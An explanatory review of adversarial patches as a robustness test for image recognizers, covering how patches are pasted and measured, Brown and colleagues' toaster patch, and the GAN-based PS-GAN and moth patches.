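# Generated Adversarial Patches as a Robustness Test for Object Recognition

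## What a patch test measures and how a patch is placed in an image

An adversarial patch is a small, visible region of an image designed to make an object recognizer err. An object recognizer is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and outputs names for the objects it shows. To test how robust a recognizer is, researchers count how many images in a labeled set it labels correctly, then paste the patch into every image and count again. The method took its present form when *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) showed that one patch could mislead a recognizer whatever else the image contained. Since 2019 researchers have also made patches with generative models, which are neural networks that produce new images. A generated patch can look like an ordinary picture, and a trained generator can make a new one for every image in a fraction of a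 second. Part of the interest is practical, since a person can paste a sticker on a traffic sign, as Li and Ji (2021) point out in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*.

### What a recognizer outputs and what a patch changes

Recognizers include classifiers, which assign one label to the whole image, and detectors, which draw a box around each object and label every box. The last step inside a classifier is usually the softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers, one per class, that add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the largest number (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*). Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a banana 0.70 for "banana" and 0.20 for "slug". If a patch moves these to 0.45 and 0.40, the label is still "banana", so the number of correct labels doesn't change. If the patch moves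 them to 0.42 and 0.43, the label becomes "slug" and is counted as an error.

Patches are a type of adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err. Most early work on adversarial examples spread faint noise over the whole image. Under the usual definition, given by Wiyatno and colleagues, the altered image x′ must lie within a small distance ε of the original x, and the predicted label must change. Researchers often measure this distance as the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 8/255, for instance, every pixel may change by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice.

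A patch has the opposite restriction. It may change only a small part of the image, but it may change that part in any way. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025), a paper on defences, puts no bound on the pixel values inside the region. The difference matters because protection against faint noise carries over only partly to patches. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) pasted patches into images for three classifiers trained to resist faint noise, and accuracy fell by 13 to 16 percentage points. Three ordinary classifiers lost 20 to 28 points. The training may have helped, but the two groups also differed in design. Some of any such drop comes from covering part of the picture, which evaluators can check with a harmless control patch of the same size.

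Adversarial patches are usually visible, but *IAP* (2025), short for invisible adversarial patch, describes an attack that confines its changes to a small region and also makes them hard to see.

### Networks that make patches

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks with opposed training goals. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from a collection of real images. Training adjusts D to raise log D(x) on real images x and log(1 − D(G(z))) on generated ones. It adjusts G to lower the second quantity, so the generated images come to resemble the collection. To make patches, researchers add another term to the generator's goal. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, write it as λ·L_adv, where L_adv measures how far the recognizer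 is from making the desired error with G(z) pasted in. The weight λ sets how much realism the patch maker gives up for a stronger attack. Researchers can also keep a trained generator fixed and search for a z whose image misleads the recognizer.

A diffusion model is trained to estimate the noise in real images to which known amounts of noise have been added. To produce a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps. A patch maker can change the starting noise, or adjust the partly denoised image at each step to raise the recognizer's error, while the noise removal keeps the result close to a natural picture. *SpaNN* (2025), a paper on finding patches in images, cites one such method, *Diffusion to confusion*, which makes natural-looking patches against detectors. The many steps make diffusion slower than a GAN, which needs only one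 pass through its generator.

Li and Ji train their patch generator directly on the recognizer's errors. They use no discriminator, so training does not push the patches to look realistic.

### Pasting the patch into the image

The evaluator resizes and crops the image, transforms the patch, builds a mask, combines image and patch, normalizes the result and passes it to the recognizer. Many recognizers learn from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and take images of 224×224 pixels, so the first step brings every photograph to that size. The second step scales and rotates the patch and moves it to its place. The mask m is an array with one weight for each pixel of the image: in the simplest case 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. The fourth step then applies the formula

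x_adv = (1 − m)·x + m·p

at every pixel. Here x is the image, and p is the patch on an otherwise empty canvas of the same size as the image. Where m is 0, the image stays as it was. Where m is 1, the patch replaces it completely.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, used only the weights 0 and 1. Li and Ji also allow weights in between, which make the patch partly transparent. For example, if an image pixel has brightness 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the patch pixel over it has brightness 0.90, a mask weight of 1 gives 0.90, while a weight of 0.6 gives 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.62. Fractional weights also arise unintentionally when a patch moves by half a pixel, because it then half covers the pixels along its border. The mask and the patch therefore have to move together, and Li and Ji apply the same shift to both.

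The formula does not depend on where the patch came from. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) replaces p with a neural network's output and optimizes the network's weights instead of the pixels. *PAD* (2024) explicitly includes the patch's location, scaling and rotation in the formula, which is useful because two papers can use the same patch but place it very differently.

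Patch size is usually given as a share of the image's pixels. A 224×224 image has 50,176 of them. Li and Ji use four square sizes, chosen to cover about 1, 2, 5 and 10% of the image:

| Patch width (pixels) | Pixels covered | Share of the image | Farthest shift from the centre along each axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 529 | 1.05% | 100.5 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 2.04% | 96 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 4.98% | 87 |
| 71 | 5,041 | 10.05% | 76.5 |

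A patch's area grows with the square of its width, so it is easy to miscalculate how much of an image it covers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) describes a patch 10 pixels wide as covering "barely 2 %" of a 224×224 image, but 100 pixels out of 50,176 is about 0.2%.

The last column shows how many pixels a patch can move from the centre in each direction before its edge leaves the image, (224 − width)/2. A 50-pixel patch can move 87 pixels, which allows 175 × 175 = 30,625 whole-pixel positions. Rotation reduces this range. Pintor and colleagues rotate their 50-pixel patches by up to 22.5 degrees, and at that angle a patch needs a box about 65 pixels wide, which leaves 79 pixels of movement. They shift patches by at most 68 pixels, so the patches always stay whole, but they never test the outermost strip of the image.

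The order of the steps matters because every step after pasting also acts on the patch. Suppose an evaluator pastes a 50 × 50 pixel patch into the corner of a 256 × 256 image and then crops the image to its central 224 × 224 pixels. The crop removes 16 pixels from every side, leaving a 34 × 34 pixel square of the patch, or 46% of its area. A patch 16 pixels wide would be removed entirely, and the evaluator would record that the recognizer withstood a patch that was never in its input. Resizing after pasting also shrinks the patch. If a 500 × 500 pixel photograph is resized to 224 × 224, a 50-pixel patch becomes about 22 pixels wide and covers 1% of the image, though the test's description might list it as 5%.

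Normalization subtracts an average from the pixel values and divides by their typical spread, so that the numbers suit the network. For the red channel of ImageNet pictures the usual values are 0.485 and 0.229, so a red value of 0.90 becomes 1.81. If the evaluator pastes an unnormalized patch into a normalized image, its red value of 0.90 corresponds to an original value of only 0.69, and the recognizer receives a duller patch than intended. The opposite error makes the patch seem more effective than it is. It occurs when patch values go beyond the range that an image file can hold, which nothing automatically prevents after normalization. Karmon and colleagues, who tested this case on purpose, compare such a patch to a very bright flashlight in someone's eye. Their reusable patches made the target class the top label in 89% of attempts when values could leave the range, and in 74% when they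 could not.

### Kinds of patch and the patch maker's access

A targeted patch is meant to make the model output one specific wrong label, chosen in advance. An untargeted patch succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, which is easier to achieve but sometimes less meaningful. Wiyatno and colleagues give the example of Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, two similar dogs that are separate classes in ImageNet. A patch that makes the model confuse one with the other counts as an untargeted success, though many people would make the same mistake.

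A patch can also be image-specific, meaning it is made separately for each image, or universal, meaning it has to work on all images. Karmon and colleagues began with patches made for a single image and a single position. They found these extremely brittle, because after a shift of one pixel the recognizer returned to its original label with high confidence. They then trained each patch over random transformations, as Brown and colleagues also did, by choosing images and positions at random. The new patches worked on images that were not used in training.

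The patch maker's access to the recognizer matters at least as much. In a white-box attack, the maker can use the recognizer's internal parameters to calculate its gradients, which show in which direction to change each patch pixel to increase the error. In a black-box attack, the maker can't use the parameters. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides black-box attacks into three types. A score-based attacker can query the recognizer and read its output probabilities, while a decision-based attacker gets only the predicted label. A transfer-based attacker doesn't query the recognizer, but makes the patch on a substitute network and relies on similar networks making similar mistakes. White-box access gives the patch maker the most information, so a recognizer that withstands transferred patches may still fail against a white-box patch made for it.

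Knowledge of a network can also guide the placement, usually through a saliency map, which shows how strongly each region of an image influences the recognizer's output. One common method, Grad-CAM, starts from the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer. Each feature map is a coarse grid of numbers that records where in the image a learned visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the score of a chosen class would change with the grid's values, averaged over all positions. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. Kazoom and colleagues use a substitute network to calculate the map for the wrong class they are targeting, and centre the patch on the map's peak. They compare this rule with placing the patch at random or at the centre of the image.

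### Counting the errors

In an invented test of 1,000 images, the recognizer labels 760 correctly without the patch. With the patch, it labels 190 of those correctly and 570 incorrectly, and it still mislabels the other 240 images. Accuracy under attack is the share of all images labelled correctly with the patch, which is 190 out of 1,000, or 19%. The attack success rate for an untargeted patch is the share of initially correct images that the recognizer mislabels with the patch, which is 570 out of 760, or 75%. The error rate over all images with the patch is 81%.

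All three figures are correct, and a paper could report any of them in its abstract. The 81% figure makes the patch look most effective, because it includes 240 errors that the recognizer made without the patch. A blank square with no effect would score 24% on the same measure. The 75% figure excludes those errors but doesn't show how accurate the recognizer was without the patch. A second recognizer might label only 500 images correctly without the patch and 190 with it. Its accuracy under attack would also be 19%, but the attack success rate would be only 62%, so a reader who compared success rates alone would think the weaker recognizer was more robust.

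Under the definitions in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy (the accuracy without a patch) multiplied by one minus the success rate, which here gives 0.76 × 0.25 = 0.19. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the success rate and accuracy under attack add up to 100% only for a recognizer with perfect clean accuracy.

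Papers use different denominators for the success rate. Kimhi and colleagues count success only among the images first labelled correctly. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all images. Dong and colleagues divide untargeted successes by the images first labelled correctly, and targeted successes by all images. Suppose the target label in the invented test is "toaster", and 228 of the 570 newly wrong images, and no other images, receive that label. Among the images first labelled correctly, the untargeted success rate is then 75% and the targeted success rate is 30%. Among all images, the targeted success rate is 23%.

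Real results vary just as widely. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) applied the ten patches of Pintor and colleagues to ten classifiers. One was ResNet-50, a standard network from the 2010s that is still used as a reference point in this field. Its accuracy fell from 82.7% to 60.9%, and the reported attack success rate was 7.0%. Since accuracy fell by nearly 22 points, a rate that low must count only images that received the patch's target label. The loss is about 26% of the images first labelled correctly, and the error rate over all images is 39%. The result for the same patches on the same network is therefore 7, 26 or 39%, depending on the measure used.

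The definition of success can change the result even when the denominator is the same. Karmon and colleagues tested image-specific patches with no limit on pixel values. The recognizer gave the target class a probability of at least 90% in 79% of configurations and ranked it first in 91%. In 98%, the original label was no longer ranked first. Pintor and colleagues also count a patch as successful when its target is among the recognizer's five highest-scoring classes. For GoogLeNet, which was not used to make the patches, this raises the success rate from 9% to 33%, because the patch often moves its target into the top five without making it first.

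*Back in Black* (2021), which compares black-box attacks that use faint noise, warns against ranking methods by their published success rates. The reported rates for two attacks on the same type of network were 92.2% and 100%, but papers differ on what counts as success. Some, for example, require an attack to stay within a fixed number of queries.

Detectors need another measure because a detector can miss an object, mislabel it or report one that is not there. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses average precision. This measure combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of real objects found, across all confidence thresholds. In the common version, AP@0.5, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

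### Choices to fix before the test

Anyone designing a patch test has to choose the images, the patch size, the placement rule, the patch maker's access to the model and the metric. Pintor and colleagues state all five choices in *ImageNet-Patch*, which makes it a convenient example.

They tested on 5,000 ImageNet images and made the patches with 20 others, since a patch tuned on the test images would look more effective than it is. For a targeted patch, the evaluator must also decide how to handle images that already show the target. These images hardly matter when there are 1,000 equally common classes, but with ten classes they make up a tenth of the test, and each one the recognizer labels correctly counts as a success for the patch even though the patch did not cause it.

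The patches are 50 pixels wide. A result for one patch size is weak evidence about a larger one. Even certified accuracy, which rests on a proof instead of trial attacks, holds only up to a stated patch size. *CertMask* (2025), a certified defence, allows the patch to have any position and content but assumes that the defender knows its dimensions.

*ImageNet-Patch* places patches randomly within the limits on shift and rotation, so its result is an average over positions. Searching each image for the worst position is a harder test and should give a lower accuracy. Pintor and colleagues made the patches on three older networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, so for every other recognizer the test is a transfer attack. They call the result approximate and say that attacking the recognizer directly would measure its robustness more accurately.

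They report clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and targeted success side by side. Calculating the untargeted success rate takes one more count, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the patch corrected a few misclassified images while causing errors on others. In the invented test, the number of images, the 760 and the 190 are enough to calculate every untargeted figure.

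## A single patch pasted at random places (Google, 2017)

Generated-patch tests grew out of *Adversarial Patch*, which Brown and four colleagues at Google presented at a machine learning conference in 2017. They adjusted the patch's pixel values directly, without a generator, until classifiers labelled most photographs containing it "toaster". Later papers use this method as a baseline for generated patches.

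### The operator and the objective

Brown and colleagues write the pasting step as a function A(p, x, l, t), the patch application operator. It takes a patch p, an image x, a location l and a transformation t, such as rotation or resizing. It transforms the patch and its mask m, moves both to l and applies the usual pasting formula.

A program has to transform the mask m before inverting it to 1 − m. If it inverts the mask first and fills the area left empty by the transformation with zeros, the photograph around a shrunken patch turns black. The formula in the workshop version of the paper inverts the mask first, but *Code from Adversarial Patch*, by Brown, Mané and colleagues, transforms it first.

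The patch they look for is

p̂ = arg max over p of E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here ŷ is the target label, and Pr is the probability the classifier assigns to it. E is the average over random images x, locations l and transformations t.

No computer can average over every combination, so the released code uses small samples. It starts with a plain grey patch, samples a few images, and chooses a random size, angle and position for the patch in each one. It pastes the patch in, calculates how each of the patch's pixel values affects the average log-probability of "toaster", and shifts each value slightly in the direction that raises that average. It then repeats this with the updated patch and new images. Making a patch for one classifier takes 500 of these steps, and the classifier never changes.

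The logarithm makes the objective different from the success rate. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 0.90 on one image and 0.001 on another, while a second patch gives it 0.30 on both. The first patch succeeds on one image and has the higher average probability. But its average log-probability is −3.5, against −1.2 for the second, so training favours the second patch even if 0.30 isn't enough to make "toaster" the top label on either image.

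### What each average buys and what it costs

The averaging comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), where it is called expectation over transformation. Athalye and colleagues wanted altered images and objects that would mislead a classifier from many viewpoints. Their best-known object is a 3D-printed turtle, which a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. They limited how visibly the object could change, and found that a wider range of transformations generally needs a larger change. They give no guarantee for views outside the chosen range. Brown and colleagues dropped the limit on visible change, so in their test a wider range needs a larger patch.

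Averaging over images makes the patch universal, so its user doesn't need to know the scene, but the patch can't exploit anything particular to one photograph. Karmon and colleagues found that patches made for a single image failed on other images unless a wide border of the original image was copied along with them.

Averaging over locations means that the user doesn't have to place the patch exactly, but the same pattern has to work against sky, grass or part of the main object. These first two averages may make the patch only modestly less effective. With no limit on pixel values, Karmon and colleagues' reusable patches made the target the top label nearly as often as their patches for one image and one position. The difference in the classifier's confidence was larger. The target reached a probability of 0.9 in 43% of cases with the reusable patches, compared with 79% with the patches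 for one image and position. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different images and targets.

Averaging over transformations lets the patch work at different distances and angles. The released code rotates the patch by up to 22.5 degrees either way and varies its diameter from a tenth of the image's width to the full width, so a circular patch covers between 0.8% and 79% of the image. Fine detail helps little in a pattern that must also work at a tenth of its full size. The patch covers 10% of the image or less at only about 29% of the random sizes, so a patch trained for one small size would probably do better at that size.

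Patch size can also be part of the objective. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a universal patch against CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. The method learns the mask together with the pattern and penalises the sum of the mask's weights, which favours smaller patches.

### Five classifiers and a photograph of a toaster

Brown and colleagues tested five ImageNet classifiers: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In the white-box single-model condition, they made a patch for one classifier and tested it on the same one. In the white-box ensemble condition, they made one patch for all five and averaged the five success rates. In the black-box condition, they made one patch for four classifiers and tested it on the fifth.

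The fifth classifier in the released code is VGG19. The training group includes VGG16, a network of the same design with three fewer layers, so success on VGG19 is weak evidence that the patch would transfer to a very different network.

For each patch size, Brown and colleagues pasted the patch at random locations into 400 randomly chosen test images. The code computes the success rate as the share of all images whose top label is "toaster", including images the classifier mislabelled before the patch was added. With 400 images, the sampling error for one classifier is about 3 percentage points either way at a success rate of 90%, and about 5 points at 50%.

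Brown and colleagues present their results in graphs, which Karmon and colleagues read as showing that a white-box patch needs to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases. Brown and colleagues also disguised the patch by keeping it close to a tie-dye pattern and shaping it like a peace sign. By Karmon and colleagues' reading, a disguised patch needs to cover about 35% of the image.

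The result also depends on how well the patch maker optimizes the patch. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) used the same method against Inception-v3 with a patch size of 25%, and the toaster patch worked on only 376 of 1,000 images. This patch worked less than half as often as the one in Karmon and colleagues' reading, though it was more than twice as large if the 25% refers to area. An evaluator with only the weaker patch would have judged Inception-v3 far more robust.

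### The tabletop and the phone app

In their best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a printed sticker of the patch on the table, and VGG16 labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

This was a white-box test, because VGG16 was one of the five classifiers used to make the patch. It shows that the patch can still work after being printed and photographed, but one scene is not enough to estimate a success rate. The paper advises readers who print the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright, which is close to the largest rotation used in training.

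Brown and colleagues also tried the sticker on Demitasse, a third-party phone app whose recognizer they had not used in training. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They suggest that the colours may be one reason, since they had not adjusted the patch for printing. This test differed from the earlier ones in both the recognizer and the physical setting, so the result can't show which weakened the patch. Separating the two effects requires trying the same patch in both pasted and printed form, as later physical tests do.

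### Does the most salient object win?

An ImageNet photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so a classifier has to learn which object is most salient, or stands out most. Brown and colleagues think the patch works because it is far more salient to the classifier than any real object. They expected a detector, which labels objects separately, to report a toaster where the patch is and to label everything else as before.

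The 99% for "toaster" fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If the raw score for "toaster" rises to 4.6 above the score for "banana", and all other scores are far lower, softmax gives "toaster" 99% and "banana" 1%, even if the raw score for "banana" hasn't changed.

*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis* describes a method that finds the pixels with the most influence on the label, masks them and checks whether the label changes. Masking the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label in 98.14% of the images on which the toaster patch had worked, and most of the masked pixels were inside the patch. The label therefore depended heavily on a few patch pixels, though masking them did not necessarily restore the correct label.

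The defence *PatchGuard* (2020) supports a narrower version of the explanation. It uses networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. A small patch can alter only a few features, so it must give them abnormally high values to change the label. In the five classifiers of Brown and colleagues, features depend on much larger areas, so a patch can also affect features centred well outside it.

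Karmon and colleagues found evidence against the explanation. They took images with a patch in place and gradually changed all the pixels to restore the original label, recording where the changes were largest. In an image of a killer whale labelled "baseball", many of the changes were outside the patch and strengthened features of the whale. They then changed the image with the sole aim of lowering the score for "baseball", and again found at least as much change outside the patch as inside. In some other images, the changes hardly touched the patch.

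The two results are compatible, because masking removes pixels completely while gradients measure the effect of small changes. A very strong patch may be hard to weaken in small steps even if it caused the error. Karmon and colleagues also present individual images without counting how often each pattern occurred. There is good evidence that the label depends on the patch, but mixed evidence that this happens because the patch is the most salient object.

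A classifier that can give several labels would test the salience explanation more directly, because with a single label, adding a false label and dropping a true one look the same. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) points out that a patch can make a multi-label classifier do either or both. If salience is the whole explanation, the toaster patch should add "toaster" and leave "banana" in place.

### When "toaster" is a mistake

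The patch looks somewhat like a toaster, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop version that it "sometimes resembles the target class". If people also see a toaster in it, "toaster" is a reasonable name for the patch, and the classifier's error is naming the patch instead of the banana. If people see only a colourful pattern, the classifier has also misidentified the patch. The success rate doesn't distinguish these cases, but evaluators could do so by asking people to name the patch on its own.

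The same problem arises without any attack because the test accepts only one correct label per image. If someone puts a real toaster next to the banana and the classifier outputs "toaster", the test counts an error even though there is a toaster in the scene.

Brown and colleagues partly address this by pasting in a photograph of a real toaster. The photograph was much less effective than the patches, so adding a picture of a toaster doesn't explain the patches' success. UvA DLC Notebooks' *Tutorial 10*, a University of Amsterdam teaching notebook, also notes that the model doesn't recognize a small toaster picture. The patches disguised as tie-dye peace signs are further evidence, because few people would call them toasters.

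But the comparison uses only one photograph, which nobody had selected for its effect on the classifiers. A photograph of another toaster, or from another angle, might do better. The released code also pastes patches through a circular mask, which removes the corners of a square picture, 21% of its area. A fairer comparison would try many toaster photographs and report the best, since the patch is the result of a long search. Even then, the patch might work by exaggerating features that real toasters have, and comparing it with ordinary photographs can't rule this out.

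The toaster photograph also can't serve as a neutral control patch, because Brown and colleagues report only how often the label becomes "toaster", not how many correct labels become wrong.

### What one average hides

An 80% success rate over random placements could mean that the patch fools the classifier at 80% of the positions on every image, or that it works at every position on 80% of the images and never on the rest. Someone free to choose the position could mislead the classifier on every image in the first case, but on only 80% of them in the second. Testing each image at one random position doesn't distinguish the two cases.

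Karmon and colleagues moved each of their reusable patches across 100 test images, testing it at every second pixel. With no limit on pixel values, on average the target label reached a probability of at least 0.9 at 83% of positions, and the original label was no longer the top prediction at 97%. The same data can also show where each image is vulnerable, which is the purpose of later work on exhaustive placement.

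The patch's position also varies less as the patch grows, because the released code keeps the whole patch inside the image. A circular patch covers the image's central point in about 1% of placements when it takes up 1% of the image, 24% when it takes up 10%, and 81% when it takes up 20%. A patch that takes up 27% or more always covers the centre. Since the main object is often near the centre, the results for large patches combine the effect of the pattern with the effect of hiding the object.

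Averages also hide differences between classes, so we can infer little about other targets from a result for "toaster" alone. With pixel values in the normal range, Karmon and colleagues' "baseball" patch succeeded 98% of the time on banana images, but their "volcano" patch only 6%. On images of hatchets, most of their 14 patches almost never worked.

Averaging several placements per image gives a steadier estimate, as long as each placement starts from a clean image. The Amsterdam notebook tests four random positions per image and leaves out images that already show the target. But its code pastes each new patch into the same stored image without restoring the original. By the fourth test, the image contains four patches, so the average overstates the effect of a single patch.

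Evaluators who use ready-made patched images should also check whether every image contains the same patch. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) describes a set of 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a toaster patch covering 5% of each. The images were saved while the patch was still being trained, so they don't all contain the same version of it. The patch was also trained on the same images used in the test.

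## The first patch generators (PS-GAN and the insect patches, 2019)

Brown and colleagues' toaster patch is a bright sticker that most people would notice, and every new patch requires another run of the optimization. In 2019 two groups trained GANs to make patches instead. *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* (Liu, Liu et al., 2019) introduced PS-GAN, which turns a small drawing into an adversarial patch that still looks like the drawing. *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers* (Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma, 2019) presented patches that resemble moths, because most drivers wouldn't find a small insect on a stop sign strange. Both groups trained the GAN itself to mislead the recognizer, instead of searching an already trained GAN for patches that would.

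Liu and colleagues also wanted to generate patches quickly. In their tests, the pixel optimization methods of Brown and Karmon took 61 to 82 seconds per patch, while PS-GAN took about 0.11 seconds. That figure almost certainly excludes training the generator, which took 250 passes through the data. The time saved therefore matters most to evaluators who need many different patches, since a universal patch only has to be made once.

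### How PS-GAN makes a patch

The user supplies a seed patch, a small ordinary picture. For traffic signs, Liu and colleagues took seeds from QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million quick drawings, because people scribble on real signs. For ImageNet photographs, they used pictures of apples, oranges and baseballs. The seeds are 16 × 16 pixels and the images 128 × 128, so a patch covers 1.6% of the image.

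The generator is a U-Net, a network that shrinks a picture and then enlarges it. Four layers reduce the seed from 16 pixels wide to a single pixel, and four more bring it back to 16. Shortcuts between the two halves carry fine detail past the narrow middle, which helps preserve the lines of the drawing.

Liu and colleagues describe the image under attack as a second input to the generator, but in their training procedure the generator receives only seeds. It turns a batch of 64 seeds into 64 patches, and the program pastes every patch into each of 64 images, for a total of 4,096 combinations. A patch made this way can suit traffic signs in general, but the generator can't adapt it to a particular sign.

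The patch goes where a Grad-CAM attention map marks the image as most important for the label. A VGG16 network computes the map, even when the recognizer under test is a different network. Training doesn't change this placement rule. Li and Ji later trained a generator to choose the pattern and the position together.

The discriminator receives the whole image, with or without a patch, and estimates the probability that it is an untouched original. The generator's training then minimizes the sum

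L = L_GAN + λ·L_patch + γ·L_adv

L_GAN is the standard GAN term. It falls when the discriminator classifies patched images as originals, which pushes the patch to match its surroundings. L_patch is the distance between the generated patch and its seed, and it keeps a scrawl similar to the original. L_adv is the logarithm of the probability that the recognizer assigns to the correct label. Liu and colleagues set γ to 1 and λ to between 0.002 and 0.005.

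If a patch lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.1, L_adv falls from −0.1 to −2.3. L_adv can keep falling after the predicted label has changed, since a drop from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers it by another 2.3. Training therefore continues to strengthen patches that already work, and only the other two loss terms preserve their appearance.

### Results on traffic signs and ImageNet

Liu and colleagues tested PS-GAN on 20 classes of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) with a small network called VY, and on four ImageNet classes (monkey, dining table, dog and cat) with VGG16. They call the setting semi-white-box because training the generator requires access to the recognizer, but making patches afterwards does not. They also made a version of PS-GAN with a much looser limit on how far the patch can differ from its seed.

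| Patch in the image | Accuracy on traffic signs | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| Unaltered seed | 85.6% | 67.6% |
| PS-GAN, close to the seed | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| PS-GAN, loose limit | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Brown and colleagues' method | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| Karmon and colleagues' method | 3.1% | 4.7% |

The unaltered seeds serve as control patches. On traffic signs, a plain scrawl lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points and the PS-GAN version lowers it by another 73, so covering part of the sign explains very little of the loss. On ImageNet, the plain seed accounts for 20 of the 63 points lost. It may hide the most important part of the object, or the recognizer may be classifying the seed instead of the object, since oranges and baseballs are also ImageNet classes.

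The figures are less precise than they look. Liu and colleagues mention 640 test images for their transfer tests, but nearly all their accuracies under attack are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each comes from a single batch of 64 images. If so, the 1.5, 3.1 and 4.7% on traffic signs correspond to one, two and three correctly classified images, too few to rank the methods. The 12.5% would be eight images, and the true accuracy could be from about 6 to 23%, still far below the 85.6% with a plain seed.

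For the black-box tests, Liu and colleagues made patches for each of seven traffic-sign networks and tried them on the other six. The networks were VY, VGG16, two variants with different activation functions, two copies trained on separate data, and a ResNet. Accuracy under these transferred patches ranged from 1.6% to 37.5%. Patches are usually most effective against the network they were made for, but VY was less accurate under every other network's patches than under its own. Its accuracy was 12.5% under its own patches and 1.6% under those made for VGG16.

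Liu and colleagues suggest that larger networks yield better patches. But patches made on a variant of VY with the same number of layers also reduced VY's accuracy, to 4.7%, and with so few images the results may be partly due to chance. Evaluators with full access to a recognizer should therefore also try patches made on other networks.

Liu and colleagues also printed four patches and stuck them on a real "Speed Limit 20" sign, and accuracy fell from 86.7% to 17.2%. They report no photographs of the sign with a plain printed scrawl, so this test has no control patch.

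### Does the attention map find the best position?

Liu and colleagues checked their placement rule by training the attack at 64 fixed positions and adjusting the distortion limit at each until the patch succeeded half the time. The positions that needed the least distortion lay where the attention map was strongest. They call the match perfect, but their evidence is a pair of pictures rather than a measurement over many images.

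Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, found a smaller benefit from placing patches at salient positions. They optimized the pixels of patches for 100 target labels against ResNet-50, then pasted them where a saliency map was highest, where it was lowest, or at random. For patches trained at random positions, moving from a random position to the most salient one raised the success rate from 95 to 96% for the 15 easiest targets, from 84 to 90% for 15 in the middle, and from 35 to 43% for the 15 hardest. Fendley and colleagues call the gain slight and not statistically significant. Choosing the least salient position had a larger effect, lowering success on the hardest targets to 24%.

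These results may differ because the patches had different aims. PS-GAN's patches are untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as a success, so hiding the most important part of the object helps them. Fendley and colleagues counted a success only when the model gave one chosen wrong label, so a patch that hid the object still had to produce that label.

### Moths on stop signs

Yakura and colleagues first trained a GAN on photographs of moths from Costa Rica until it produced moth-like pictures. They then continued training with an extra loss term that falls as the recognizer gets closer to predicting a chosen wrong label. The discriminator compares the patch with real moths but doesn't see the image the patch will be placed in, so a moth can look realistic and still clash with the light or colours around it. They also trained a new generator for every pair of image and target label, so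 their method can't produce patches instantly for new images as PS-GAN can.

Their patch-based method pastes the moths at random positions and angles during training, as Brown and colleagues did with the toaster patch, so that the moths work wherever they are placed.

Their other method also searches for a good position. Ordinary gradients are of little use here because a tiny change in position leaves the patch on the same pixels, so the recognizer's output doesn't change. Yakura and colleagues instead used parameter-exploring policy gradients (PEPG), a reinforcement learning technique. The program draws positions and angles at random from a bell curve, tries them on the recognizer, and moves the centre of the curve towards those that worked best. For example, if the centre is at pixel (100, 100), the program might try (110, 95) and its mirror image, (90, 105). If the moth misleads the recognizer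 more at (110, 95), the centre shifts in that direction. The curve's width also changes, so the search can narrow once it finds a promising area. The generator trains at the same time, on moths pasted at the positions being tried.

The first test tried to make a traffic-sign classifier with a reported accuracy of 95.7% label 256 × 256 pixel images of stop signs as "Speed Limit 80". With moths 128 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the image, the position search produced 100 successful images in about 6 minutes. The patch-based method took about an hour. Moths 32 pixels wide did not succeed within 20,000 training steps.

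Yakura and colleagues then attacked Inception-v3 with 50 pairs of ImageNet photographs and target labels from a 2017 competition. A pair counted as a success if the method produced 100 working images within 50,000 steps. With 32-pixel moths, which cover 1.1% of the image, the position search succeeded on five pairs and the patch-based method on none. With 128-pixel moths, which cover 18%, the position search succeeded on 49 pairs and found 91 working images for the other.

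The result of 49 out of 50 shows that working moths exist for almost every pair and that the search can find them. It doesn't measure how often a generated moth works, because a method with many thousands of attempts can pass this test even if most of its moths fail.

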